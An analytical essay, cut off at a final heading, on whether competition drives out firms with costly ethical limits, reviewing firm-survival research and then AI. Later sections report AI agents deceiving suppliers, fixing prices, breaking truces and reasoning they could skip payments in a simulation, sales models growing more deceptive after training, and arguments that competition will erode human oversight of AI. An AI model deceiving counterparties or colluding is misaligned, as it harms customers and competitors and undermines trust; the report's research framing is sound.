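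Much of the productivity gap between firms is also temporary. In an earlier version of *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues estimate that an American factory keeps about 60% to 70% of its productivity advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next, though they warn that their data are not ideal for this estimate. At 65%, only about an eighth of the gap remains after five years. A factory that is behind may just be having a bad year, so competition has little time to drive it out before it recovers. A constrained firm's disadvantage doesn't fade, because the rule that causes it stays the same.

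We can't infer how quickly weak firms disappear from the spread alone, because new ones keep opening. Suppose 100 badly run bakeries open in a country every year. If a fifth of all badly run bakeries close each year, their number settles at 500, compared with 1,000 if a tenth close. There are plenty of bad bakeries in either case, but the typical one lasts twice as long in the second.

In a 2007 study, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored the management practices of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, yet every country had a long tail of very badly managed ones. Bad management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that passed control to the eldest son.

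A later experiment by Bloom and colleagues suggests why such firms last. They gave free management consulting to some textile firms near Mumbai and compared them with similar firms that got much less help. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the advice had opened more plants. Before the experiment, however, these firms had survived for years without practices that were standard elsewhere. Import tariffs protected them, and their better-run competitors were slow to expand because owners hesitated to trust managers from outside the family.

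### What predicts closure

Firms often close even when they have no particular disadvantage. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics counted about 309,000 business deaths in 2023, or 10.8% of active businesses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 34.7% of the American business establishments that opened in 2013 were still operating in 2023, an average loss of 10% a year. (An establishment is a single location, so a chain can close one and survive.) Many of the owners retired or found something better to do. Researchers measuring how a costly rule affects closures have to separate its effect from these other causes.

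Most studies of closure observe a plant's revenue rather than its physical output, so they can mismeasure productivity. Suppose one bakery makes 120 loaves with the same amount of ingredients and labour that another uses to make 100. If the first charges $2.75 a loaf and the second charges $3.30, both take in $330. Measured by revenue, they are equally productive, although the first is 20% more efficient.

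Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying American industries where the records give quantities and prices separately, including white bread, ready-mixed concrete and ice. More efficient plants charged less, so studies based on revenue had understated how much efficiency helps a plant survive. But competition selects for profitability, which also depends on how much customers want to buy from a plant at a given price. This demand varied greatly between plants, and the differences affected survival several times as much as differences in physical efficiency did.

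A bakery's survival may therefore depend far more on how many people walk past its door than on a flour policy that adds 3% to its costs.

Stronger competition makes weak firms close sooner, as the theory predicts. In *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues compared Colombian industries whose tariffs changed by different amounts in a trade reform. Where foreign competition increased more, a factory's productivity and the demand for its products had a larger effect on whether it closed.

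### Weaker responses since 2000

Weak firms can also lose market share by growing more slowly than their rivals. Statisticians track this with job reallocation, the sum of jobs created at growing businesses and jobs lost at shrinking ones. In the United States, it equaled roughly a third of all jobs each year in the 1980s and about a quarter in the 2010s.

Decker and colleagues found that productivity differences between businesses had grown but that businesses responded to them less, so reallocation did not slow because businesses had become more alike. In the earlier version of their paper, they compare an average high-tech manufacturing plant with one about 1.5 times as productive. The table shows how many percentage points a year faster employment grew at the more productive plant, counting closures as lost jobs. Young firms are those less than five years old.

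| Period | Plants of young firms | Plants of older firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 13 | 6 |
| 1990s | 16 | 5 |
| 2000s | 9 | 3 |

Decker and colleagues think changing size has become harder or more expensive for businesses, though they do not identify the obstacle. Among young high-tech firms in the whole economy, the response after 2000 was about two thirds of its 1990s peak.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary from an American research organization, objects that the years after 2000, unlike those before, include the crash of 2008–9. A credit crisis can close good firms along with bad ones, which would temporarily weaken the link between productivity and growth. Decker and colleagues tried to account for this by letting that link vary with changes in each state's unemployment rate. This helps with ordinary recessions, but a banking crisis may have effects that unemployment figures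 don't capture.

These growth rates provide a check on the earlier estimate, based on reinvested profits, that the side-street baker would take 77 years to fall from half of the market to a tenth. The baker's flour policy adds about 2.7% to costs, which is roughly a fifteenth of the productivity gap in the table, measured in logarithms. If the effect on growth is also a fifteenth as large, the rival grows 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the baker, and the same fall in market share takes 200 to 1,100 years.

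The true figure is probably lower. Owners have little reason to build a new bakery for an advantage that will mostly be gone in five years, and they would respond more strongly to a lasting one. Measurement errors also make the response look weaker than it is, and bakeries differ from high-tech factories. Still, the comparison suggests that 77 years is closer to a fast case than a typical one, since that figure is for a rival that reinvests everything and can always sell the extra bread.

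### Employers audited in New York

None of these studies looks at owners who give up profit on purpose. Research on employers who discriminate comes closest, because in Becker's theory these employers give up profit to satisfy a taste for discrimination. Economists debated for decades whether competition removes such employers before anyone checked which ones had closed.

Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, followed up the employers from an experiment she and her colleagues had run in New York City in 2004. They sent teams of three young men, one black, one white and one Latino, to apply in person for the same jobs with equivalent résumés. White applicants got a callback or an offer 31% of the time, Latino applicants 25% and black applicants 15%. Pager later found 139 of the employers in the 2004 records of a commercial business database. Of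 these, 33 had favoured the white or Latino applicant over the black one. By 2010, 36% of those 33 had disappeared from the database, compared with 17% of the others.

Of the 33 firms that discriminated, 12 closed, compared with 18 of the 106 that did not. The discriminators' odds of closing were 2.8 times as high, but with so few closures the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.2 to 6.7. If three of the 12 had stayed open, the difference would have been small enough to attribute to chance.

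Pager checked whether the discriminating firms were simply smaller, poorer or in riskier industries. Controlling for all these differences at once barely changed the result. She could not rule out that bad management led firms both to discriminate and to close. Employers often told interviewers that they hired on a "gut feeling", and someone who chooses staff that way may choose investments that way too.

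The size of the effect makes this explanation quite likely. Turning away a black applicant costs an employer little when an equally good white or Latino applicant wants the same job at the same wage. That cost alone seems unlikely to more than double a firm's chance of closing within six years.

The audit also measured prejudice only roughly, since each employer saw just one team. The callback rates imply that at least 29% of employers called back none of the three men. These employers had no chance to show a preference, so they were counted as not discriminating. Such misclassification usually hides a real difference in survival between the two groups. It could also create a false one if firms that were hiring in 2004 differed from the rest in some other way that affected whether they were still in business in 2010.

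The financial crisis of 2008 fell in the middle of the study period. Pager considers this an advantage because costly habits hurt firms more in a recession, and more closures are available to study. But the result may not apply to ordinary years. On average, the discriminators closed at a rate of about 7% a year and the others at about 3%. If these rates continued and no new firms opened, two groups that started at equal size would have about one discriminator left for every nine other firms after 50 years.

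### Austrian start-ups

*Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2014) covered far more firms but had no direct measure of discrimination. Women in Austria earned less than men, so if they were equally productive, an employer who avoided hiring them was paying extra. Weber and Zulehner therefore treated a share of women unusually far below the industry average as a sign of prejudice.

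In the 2009 version of their paper, Weber and Zulehner use social security records up to 2006 to track 29,935 firms that opened from 1978 onwards. The quarter of firms with the lowest share of women relative to their industry closed at a rate about a fifth higher than firms with a typical share. They estimate that this amounts to 18 fewer months in business.

The 18-month figure needs care because it comes from applying the higher closure rate to a median time in the records of 6.25 years, and that median includes firms that were still open in 2006 or whose records ended for some other reason. Only about a quarter of the firms are recorded as closing. That suggests a closure rate of around 4% a year, and a fifth of that is less than one percentage point.

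A firm may have few women without being prejudiced. One with five employees can't match an industry average of 50%, and it may hire mostly men because few women applied. But the link between having few women and closing sooner was stronger among larger firms, where it should be weaker if chance explained it, because chance matters less there. Weber and Zulehner also examined cases where the pool of new hires in a region and industry happened to contain more men. Firms that hired more men for this reason also seemed to close sooner, which is evidence against bad management being the cause of both the discrimination and the closures. Some of these estimates were very imprecise, though, and an industry that is suddenly hiring mostly men may be changing in other ways that threaten new firms.

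Firms with more women than average lasted no longer than typical firms. If hiring women simply saved money, the firms with the most women should have lasted longest. Weber and Zulehner's model predicts that competition mainly removes the most prejudiced employers, and they interpret the pattern as support for the model. The pattern could also mean that firms with unusually few women have something else in common, such as older technology.

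Other early hiring decisions predict closure too. *The Role of Vacancy Posting and Unemployed Hiring in Start-up Success* (Angel, Eppel and colleagues, 2025), a study of Austrian start-ups that Weber co-wrote, found that firms that reported vacancies to the public employment service lasted longer. Firms that hired unemployed people in their first six months had a higher risk of closing, while those that did so in the next six months had a lower risk. A new firm's hiring probably reflects how well it is doing and how carefully it plans, since the unemployed seem unlikely to become better workers after six months. Its share of women could reflect the same things.

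Among the firms that survived five years, those that began with the fewest women increased the female share of their workforce the most. Weber and Zulehner conclude that employers learned from the market and changed their hiring. Some of the increase would have happened without any learning. The average new firm had 11 employees, so many of those with very few women had so few by chance and would move towards the average as they hired more people.

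In Weber and Zulehner's model, prejudiced employers don't know at first how much their prejudice costs them. They learn this from their profits and then shrink or close, but new prejudiced employers keep entering, so discrimination persists in the market. Owners who know from the start what their rule costs should be less likely to close for this reason.

### Banks and factories under pressure

In the mid-1970s, American states still restricted where banks could open, which protected existing banks from competition. The states gradually lifted these restrictions over the next 25 years. *The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan, 2001) used data from 1976 to 1994 to see what happened to bank employees. After deregulation, men's wages fell by about 12% and women's by only 3%. If women had earned $70 for every $100 that men earned before deregulation, they would have earned about $77 for every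 $100 that men earned afterward.

The banks had apparently been sharing the profits they earned while protected from competition with their workers, mainly with men, and had less to share once competition reduced those profits. Men may also have held more of the jobs that received a share, so the cut would have affected them more even if nobody preferred men for the same job. Pager makes the related objection to all studies of this kind that a smaller wage gap is hard to attribute to less discrimination, because many things affect relative wages, including changes in who works in an industry.

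Black (1999), in *Competition and Discrimination*, describes a way to separate the effect of competition from some of these other influences. Foreign trade can affect men's and women's wages without affecting discrimination, for example by moving production abroad. Her trade study therefore compares industries that a few firms had dominated with industries that were already competitive and faced a similar rise in imports. Employers in the competitive industries should already have had little room to discriminate, so any additional change in the industries that a few firms had dominated is more likely to come from competition.

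Neither comparison shows whether prejudiced employers went out of business. Existing banks could have changed how they paid people without any of them closing. The theory that owners under pressure give up a costly preference fits the evidence on banks at least as well as the theory that competition replaces those owners.

Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske came closer to testing replacement in 2002. They found that American factories employing a higher proportion of women were more profitable, especially those with market power. According to Pager's summary, however, these factories did not grow faster over five years, and ownership changes didn't follow the pattern that selection would predict either. Owners who discriminated appear to have earned lower profits without being displaced by those who didn't. Five years may have been too short for that to happen.

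### How long a disadvantage takes to show

Researchers can detect a disadvantage in exit rates more easily when they can follow more firms. Suppose ordinary firms close at a rate of 10% a year and constrained firms at a somewhat higher rate. The table shows when the difference would reach twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

| Constrained firms closing each year | With 100 firms of each kind | With 1,000 firms of each kind |
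|---|---|---|
| 11% | Never | 14 years |
| 12% | Never | 2 years |
| 15% | 4 years | Less than 1 year |
| 20% | 1 year | Less than 1 year |

"Never" means the difference would probably look like chance even after every firm had closed. A study of a few hundred firms that finds no effect is therefore very weak evidence about a rule that costs only a few percent.

The effect of a given loss of profit on the closure rate is much harder to estimate. For the side-street baker, whose return is three percentage points below the normal 6%, the growth figures suggest that the loss raises the annual closure rate by no more than about one percentage point. An increase that small would take 14 years or more to detect among a thousand such bakeries. The figures probably understate the effect of a permanent disadvantage, and if the true increase is two points, two years would be enough. However, the baker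 can pay the bills and may not seriously consider closing until the ovens need replacing or retirement comes. A reasonable range is therefore 5 to 30 years, even with a thousand bakeries, and the effect could easily be too small to detect at all.

The range is narrower for a firm that loses cash. If the flour policy cost ten points of return instead of three, the bakery would pay out $20,000 a year more than it took in, and savings of $50,000 would last two and a half years. A disadvantage of this size should show in exit rates within about one to six years, depending on what owners have saved and can borrow.

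Both ranges are rough judgements and could be wrong by a factor of three or more. Pager, and separately Weber and Zulehner, followed employers until they closed but never measured how much discrimination cost them. Hellerstein and colleagues had data on profits but followed growth and ownership for only five years. Nobody seems to have measured how much an owner's principle costs a firm and then followed that firm long enough to see whether it closed.

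## What AI changes about competitive selection

Most of the evidence on how slowly weak firms disappear comes from decades when people made nearly all of a firm's decisions. Several writers on AI risk expect competition to work much faster once AI systems make those decisions. Their main worry is that humanity will lose control of AI, and part of their argument is that firms with weak limits on their AI will beat those with strong limits.

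### The argument for faster selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines companies that give AI agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company might use "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may behave just as well most of the time, but it can break the law when doing so would be profitable and nobody would notice, while the stricter agent can't. Agents with weaker limits therefore generally do better, and other companies copy them. The same reasoning applies to lawful conduct that some owners forbid and others allow.

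Hendrycks takes his conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection, like selection among firms, requires lasting differences that affect success. AI removes much of Penrose's doubt about whether such differences last, because a company can copy an AI system exactly. Hendrycks adds that selection depends on the number of generations rather than years, and that many generations of AI could pass within minutes.

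Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI agents become selfish. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions than people about investments and supply chains, so companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind. Investors would also move their money to businesses that can expand by buying computing power instead of training staff. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, while few such taxes or rules apply to AI. Kulveit and colleagues think those who give in to these pressures will eventually displace those who resist.

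### Breeders, plateaus and slow customers

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Farmers decide which animals reproduce, and they have bred many to be docile. Companies likewise decide which AI systems to keep, so they can select for obedience even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could be very dangerous if they escaped human supervision and reproduced on their own.

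The comparison between selecting AI systems and breeding is reassuring about AI turning against its owner, but less reassuring about AI harming others, because breeders select for the traits they want themselves. A company that wants profit may keep an AI sales agent that obeys its managers but misleads its customers, as long as the customers keep buying.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption also matters for firms, because if progress stopped while AI still needed people to check its work, every company would have to pay for the checks, and a company that insisted on them would be at no disadvantage.

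Rapid revision of AI agents speeds up competitive selection less than it seems to. A company could rewrite its agent's instructions a thousand times an hour, but it wouldn't know which version earned the most until customers had paid, complained or returned the product. Selection could keep pace with the rewriting only if the company found a substitute for real customers.

### Growing faster or copying

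Hendrycks supports his conditions with the Price equation, which describes how a trait becomes more or less common. Applied to firms, it separates two ways in which an ethical limit can become rarer. Firms without the limit may grow faster, or firms that have it may drop it. Suppose constrained firms hold a share *s* of the market and a fraction *d* of them drop their limit at the end of the year. Then

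change in *s* = −[*s* × (1 − *s*) × (*U* − *C*) + *d* × *s* × *C*] ÷ *A*

Here a dollar of capital grows to *U* in unconstrained firms, to *C* in constrained firms, and to *A* on average across all firms. If constrained bakeries have half of the market and grow by 3% a year while the others grow by 6%, the constrained bakeries' share falls by 0.7 percentage points in a year. If one in twenty of them also drops the limit, their share falls by another 2.5 points. AI could therefore make a limit disappear much faster just by making it easier for firms to copy less scrupulous rivals.

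### What exact copying does

Good methods used to spread slowly because people had to learn them. The better-run textile firms near Mumbai hesitated to expand because their owners didn't trust managers from outside the family. Owners would have less reason to hesitate if they could run a new mill with a copy of the AI that already manages the old one. It would also matter less that one manager has trouble watching six shops. Efficient firms could then expand faster and push weaker ones out sooner.

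A firm constrained by an ethical limit can also copy its rivals. Suppose its costs are 8% higher than those of the best firm, with three points due to the limit and five to poor management. If it uses the same AI as its rival to manage stock and staff, most of the five points may disappear, which would help it survive. But once firms are equally well managed, fewer other differences between them remain, so a limit that raises costs by 3% is more likely to determine which of them closes.

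Copying also makes the limit easier to abandon. A bank that wants its staff to press customers harder has to retrain them, and some will object. If it uses AI instead, it may only have to delete a sentence from the instructions to make the same change at every branch overnight.

### When AI does more of the work

A limit on a firm's AI affects only the work that the AI does, so the same limit lowers profit more as AI takes over more tasks. If a rule lowers the profit on sales handled by AI by 5%, it lowers the firm's total profit from sales by about 0.5% when AI handles a tenth of those sales, and by the full 5% when AI handles all of them.

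Human oversight costs firms more than most other ethical limits do. Suppose a loan decision takes $20 worth of an employee's time, while an AI system can make it for 50 cents. A lender that pays someone $5 to check each of the AI's decisions spends $5.50 per loan, which is much less than $20 but eleven times what a rival spends without the check. That ratio grows as AI gets cheaper. Instructing the AI not to lend to people who are unlikely to manage the repayments adds almost nothing to the cost of a decision, and the lender gives up only the profit on those loans. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have a stronger case that competition will remove human oversight than that it will remove ethical limits in general.

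AI also weakens the advantage honest firms gain when workers accept lower pay to work for them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that harmful industries could easily hire competent AI workers instead of people. A firm with few human employees also has fewer people who might report its misconduct to a regulator or a newspaper.

### Cheaper entry and thinner rents

AI can make it much cheaper to start a business that sells advice, design or software, because the founder needs fewer employees. It lowers the cost of starting a bakery less, because a bakery still needs permits and ovens. Where entry becomes cheaper, rents from scarce skills shrink, and firms with ethical constraints lose the extra profit that covered the cost of those constraints. Rents from locations, licences and patents should last longer.

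Customers may also become quicker to switch. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, consider a future in which AI assistants shop for people and deal directly with sellers' AI. An assistant that compares every seller's price leaves each seller a thinner margin, which limits how much it can spend on ethical commitments.

However, a shopping assistant could read things that few human shoppers would, such as an audit of working conditions on wheat farms. Customers who care about those conditions could then find the scrupulous baker and pay extra for the bread. The effect of shopping assistants on constrained firms therefore depends on what customers ask the assistants to look for and how easily sellers can fool the assistants.

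### When every firm has the same limit

Most firms pay to use a supplier's AI model rather than build their own. If the supplier forbids a use, the limit applies to all its customers, and none can drop it alone. In the formula, *s* is then 1, so differences in growth don't affect the limit. Hendrycks describes an optimistic scenario of this kind, in which a single responsible laboratory sells human-level AI to everyone and so decides how nearly all AI agents behave. He considers it highly improbable because he expects many developers to compete.

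El and Zou ran into such a limit when they tried to train OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on election messages through the company's online service, which rejected the job because of its subject. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media. They were still able to do their election research with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can download and modify.

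A supplier's limit protects constrained firms only if their rivals can't get an equally good model elsewhere. Otherwise competition shifts to the suppliers, and those with strict limits may lose customers to those with lax ones.

### Training AI on simulated customers

El and Zou used simulated customers, so a company would not have to wait for real ones. For each of 1,024 electronic products, a model wrote competing sales pitches based on the product's description. GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers with different life stories, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In another version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and with social media posts about news articles. El and Zou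 told the models to stay truthful.

The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on new products, candidates and articles, and GPT-4o checked what they wrote for falsehoods and other harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of the contests.

| Task and model | Gain in contests won (points) | Messages with false claims, untrained | Messages with false claims, trained |
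|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained models won more often in all six cases and made more false claims in five of them. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

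El and Zou summarize the sales results as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points in sales raised deception by 5.7%, and the method that raised deception by 14% gained 5.9 points. Their headline figures for elections also combine results from different models.

The 14% rise also amounts to only about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it found 26 misleading pitches both before and after training.

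In this experiment, deception mostly accompanied success and contributed little to it. Even if each of the three additional misleading pitches turned a certain defeat into a certain win, together they would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points. Falsehoods increased most in Qwen's social media posts, and by the same reasoning that increase explains less than half of the gain there. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing or exaggeration that GPT-4o didn't count as false.

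El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by facts such as age and income instead of life stories. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist language in campaigns by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

Real people also compared pairs of product descriptions, and they chose the trained Llama model's version 520 times out of 925. Training on simulated customers can therefore help a firm win real ones. The test doesn't show whether the false claims attracted people, or whether they would have returned the watch case after learning the claims were false.

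Later studies found the link between success and deception in some settings but not others. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that agents trained to get the best deal in bargaining became more deceptive, although the training did not directly reward deception. When two such agents bargained with each other, they destroyed value instead of sharing it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behavior after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on the rewards it receives.

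### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests what existing models do when their only task is to make money. Its first simulation, described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), measured whether an AI agent could stay coherent through a long series of simple tasks. In the second version, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that some suppliers are adversarial. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can send each other messages and money.

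Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, ended the year with just over $8,000 on average, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500, according to the news site Futurism. The website Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 falsely told one supplier it was buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount. In the Arena, it persuaded all three of its competitors to fix prices.

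Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and showed none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, but it earned much less than they did. Most of its failures had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and charged much more than its competitors for a Coke, although customers nearly always bought the cheapest drinks. The possible exception is its weak bargaining. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and lies may have helped it do so.

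Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5, which behaved worse. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it lied to a supplier about a competing offer and was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. It finished behind Opus 4.8, which accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never did. A firm that refuses to join a cartel can profit by undercutting it, so GPT-5.5's refusal may not have reduced its profit.

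In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a vending machine alone, the best score so far, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. In the Arena, where it competed with other models, it made about $7,000, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made $7,400 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for the GPT model, which earned the most, and one for Kimi, which earned the least.

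### Whether misconduct paid

A lie that wins a 40% discount clearly raises the profit on that purchase. It is much harder to tell whether misconduct raised an agent's profit over the whole year, because the models differ in skill as well as in honesty. A fair test would run the same model with and without a rule against lying.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) compares bidding agents explicitly permitted to deceive with agents whose instructions don't mention deception. Permission led them to lie more but not to win more. One group of strong models won 80% of the time without permission and 66% with it. Agents deceived to some extent under both conditions, so the results don't show how lying compares with honesty. This was also only a baseline test. The paper's subtitle, "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins", refers to agents that go on to change their strategies.

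In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by picking content, some of it harmful. The three agents that made the fewest harmful picks took the top three places. The two that made the most came last and had 25% and 29% of their picks removed. Nine of the ten would have scored higher if each of their harmful picks had earned their own average score for harmless content. This assumes that extra harmless picks would have scored as well as the earlier ones. A penalty in one round also didn't make the agents choose more safely in the next.

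These results weaken the argument that agents with more options do better. An extra option can't hurt an agent that uses it only when doing so is profitable, provided customers don't mind that the agent has it. Today's agents often use harmful options when doing so is unprofitable. More capable agents may judge profitability better, so the poor returns to misconduct in these experiments may not last.

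The rules of a market also affect whether misconduct is profitable. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) studies simulated online markets where sellers have reputations to protect. Adding warrants, a kind of seller guarantee, nearly eliminated deception when sellers faced higher fees or financial distress, and it raised both sellers' profits and the benefits to buyers. In a price war, deception returned to about the level in markets without warrants. This fits the theory that firms can least afford good conduct when margins are thin.

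Some misconduct also requires another party's cooperation. *CoffeeBench* (2026), which simulates a coffee supply chain run by AI agents, notes that whether misconduct occurs depends on the other party as well as the agent that proposes it. A firm whose AI refuses to fix prices can therefore sometimes prevent the harm altogether, because its competitors can't replace it as easily as they could replace a single supplier or customer.

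None of these experiments shows firms disappearing from a market over many years. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic experiments with AI agents are generally small and heavily restricted, and often involve only two agents. Some models also detect that they are in a simulation. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because its customers weren't real. This makes it hard to predict how it would treat real customers.

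### How quickly businesses are adopting AI

AI can affect selection only in firms that use it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising at a similar pace, half of all firms will use AI in roughly three to five years. But many of them will use it to draft emails or summarize documents rather than to decide how to treat customers.

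The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. If AI hasn't noticeably changed a firm's profit, limiting that AI probably hasn't cost the firm much.

However, profits can understate competitive pressure. If every bakery uses AI to cut its costs by ten cents a loaf, free entry lowers the price by ten cents, and no bakery reports higher profit. A bakery that didn't use AI would lose ten cents on every loaf. The McKinsey figure is therefore consistent with strong selection against firms that don't use AI, although 2026 seems early for selection against firms that use it with restrictions.

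### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies that develop AI face stronger competitive pressure than most companies that use it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

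Anthropic was growing fast at the time. In May 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported that chief executive Dario Amodei said revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of about 80 times in the first quarter. A lack of customers therefore can't explain the change. But a growing company can still depend on investors, who may object if it pauses while competitors release new models.

The new condition about competitors resembles the replacement excuse. That excuse is more plausible here than in most industries, because the danger from a very powerful AI system may be much the same whichever company builds it. But it still holds only if a pause wouldn't persuade any competitor to slow down too. Anthropic has shown some restraint since dropping the pledge, announcing in August 2026 that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

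This is one decision by one AI developer. A developer that pauses may have nothing new to sell while its rivals improve their models. But a bank that tells its AI not to press confused customers loses only the sales it would have made by pressing them, and it can keep using each new model as it comes out.

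## How long a firm that restricts its AI would last

Consider a firm that collects overdue bills for hospitals and phone companies. AI agents negotiate with the people who owe money, and the owners forbid them to press anyone who seems confused, although the law allows it. The agents then need more calls to recover the same amount. How long the firm can last depends largely on its unit-cost gap, the percentage by which its service costs more than a rival's:

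unit-cost gap = share of costs that AI work makes up × rise in the cost of that work

If AI work makes up 30% of a firm's costs and the restriction makes that work 5% more expensive, the firm's total costs rise by 1.5%. Both inputs are assumptions, as are all inputs below without a named source.

A restriction may also lose the firm business instead of raising its costs. Suppose the firm spends $170,000 a year on AI, and its agents pass up work that would have earned $34,000 in profit. That loss is equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of AI work. Where AI is cheap and handles valuable business, the equivalent rise can easily exceed 100%.

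### What the inputs look like today

AI makes up far less than 30% of most firms' costs. In a survey of 2,360 executives worldwide, reported in WICPA's *Survey* (2026), companies expected to spend about 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.8% in 2025. The consulting firm BCG put the figure at 2.0% for financial institutions. Smaller companies spend a smaller share. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, median revenue is $46 million and median planned AI investment is $35,000, less than 0.1% of that revenue.

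The averages also hide large differences between firms. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of American firms planned to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Spending may understate how much work AI affects. Workers reported using generative AI for 6.3% of their hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

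A few firms are already past 30%. Tom's Hardware's *Talent over tokens* reports that a company with a four-person team spent over $113,000 on AI in one month. If each person cost $15,000 a month, AI would make up about 65% of the combined cost of staff and AI.

The rise in the cost of AI work is harder to estimate, because nobody seems to have measured it in a real firm. As a rough guide, El and Zou found that their text-feedback training raised the share of sales contests a model won by 3.2 percentage points on average. A firm that refused to train its AI this way would win 46.8% of contests to its rival's 53.2%, so it would need about 14% more pitches per sale.

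The rise could be much larger if nobody punishes misconduct. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, a seller can make four good units and earn 16, or pass off nine poor ones as good and earn 54. These numbers are assumptions of the simulation, so they illustrate the incentive but don't measure it in real markets.

Restricting its AI could also save a firm money. *MemeEconomy* compared ten AI models under ordinary conditions and after a warning that their survival depended on a financial target. All ten chose harmful content more often after the warning, but six earned a lower return. A rule against harmful content might have saved those six money, although the warning may have changed their other choices too.

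Data on profit margins and capital are easier to find. The next table uses NYU Stern's *Margin/ ROIC by Sector (US)* (2026). The table's third column is calculated from the margin, without accounting for interest payments or any tax saved on the extra cost.

| Sector | After-tax operating margin | Unit-cost gap that would use up the margin | Capital as a share of yearly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery and food shops | 1.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
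| Airlines | 4.5% | 4.7% | 56% |
| Trucking | 6.4% | 6.8% | 68% |
| All non-financial companies | 12.3% | 14% | 70% |
| Railroads | 31.1% | 45% | 217% |

Other sources give similar margins for large companies. American manufacturers had an after-tax profit margin of 11.8% in the last quarter of 2025 (Industrial Supply Magazine, *Manufacturers' Q4-25 after-tax profits inch up 2.1%*, 2026). *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Net Profit Margin in More Than 15 Years* (Butters, 2026) reports that S&P 500 companies had a net margin of 13.4% in early 2026, the highest since records began in 2009. Estimates based on these margins may therefore be too generous for an ordinary year.

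### A market priced at rivals' costs

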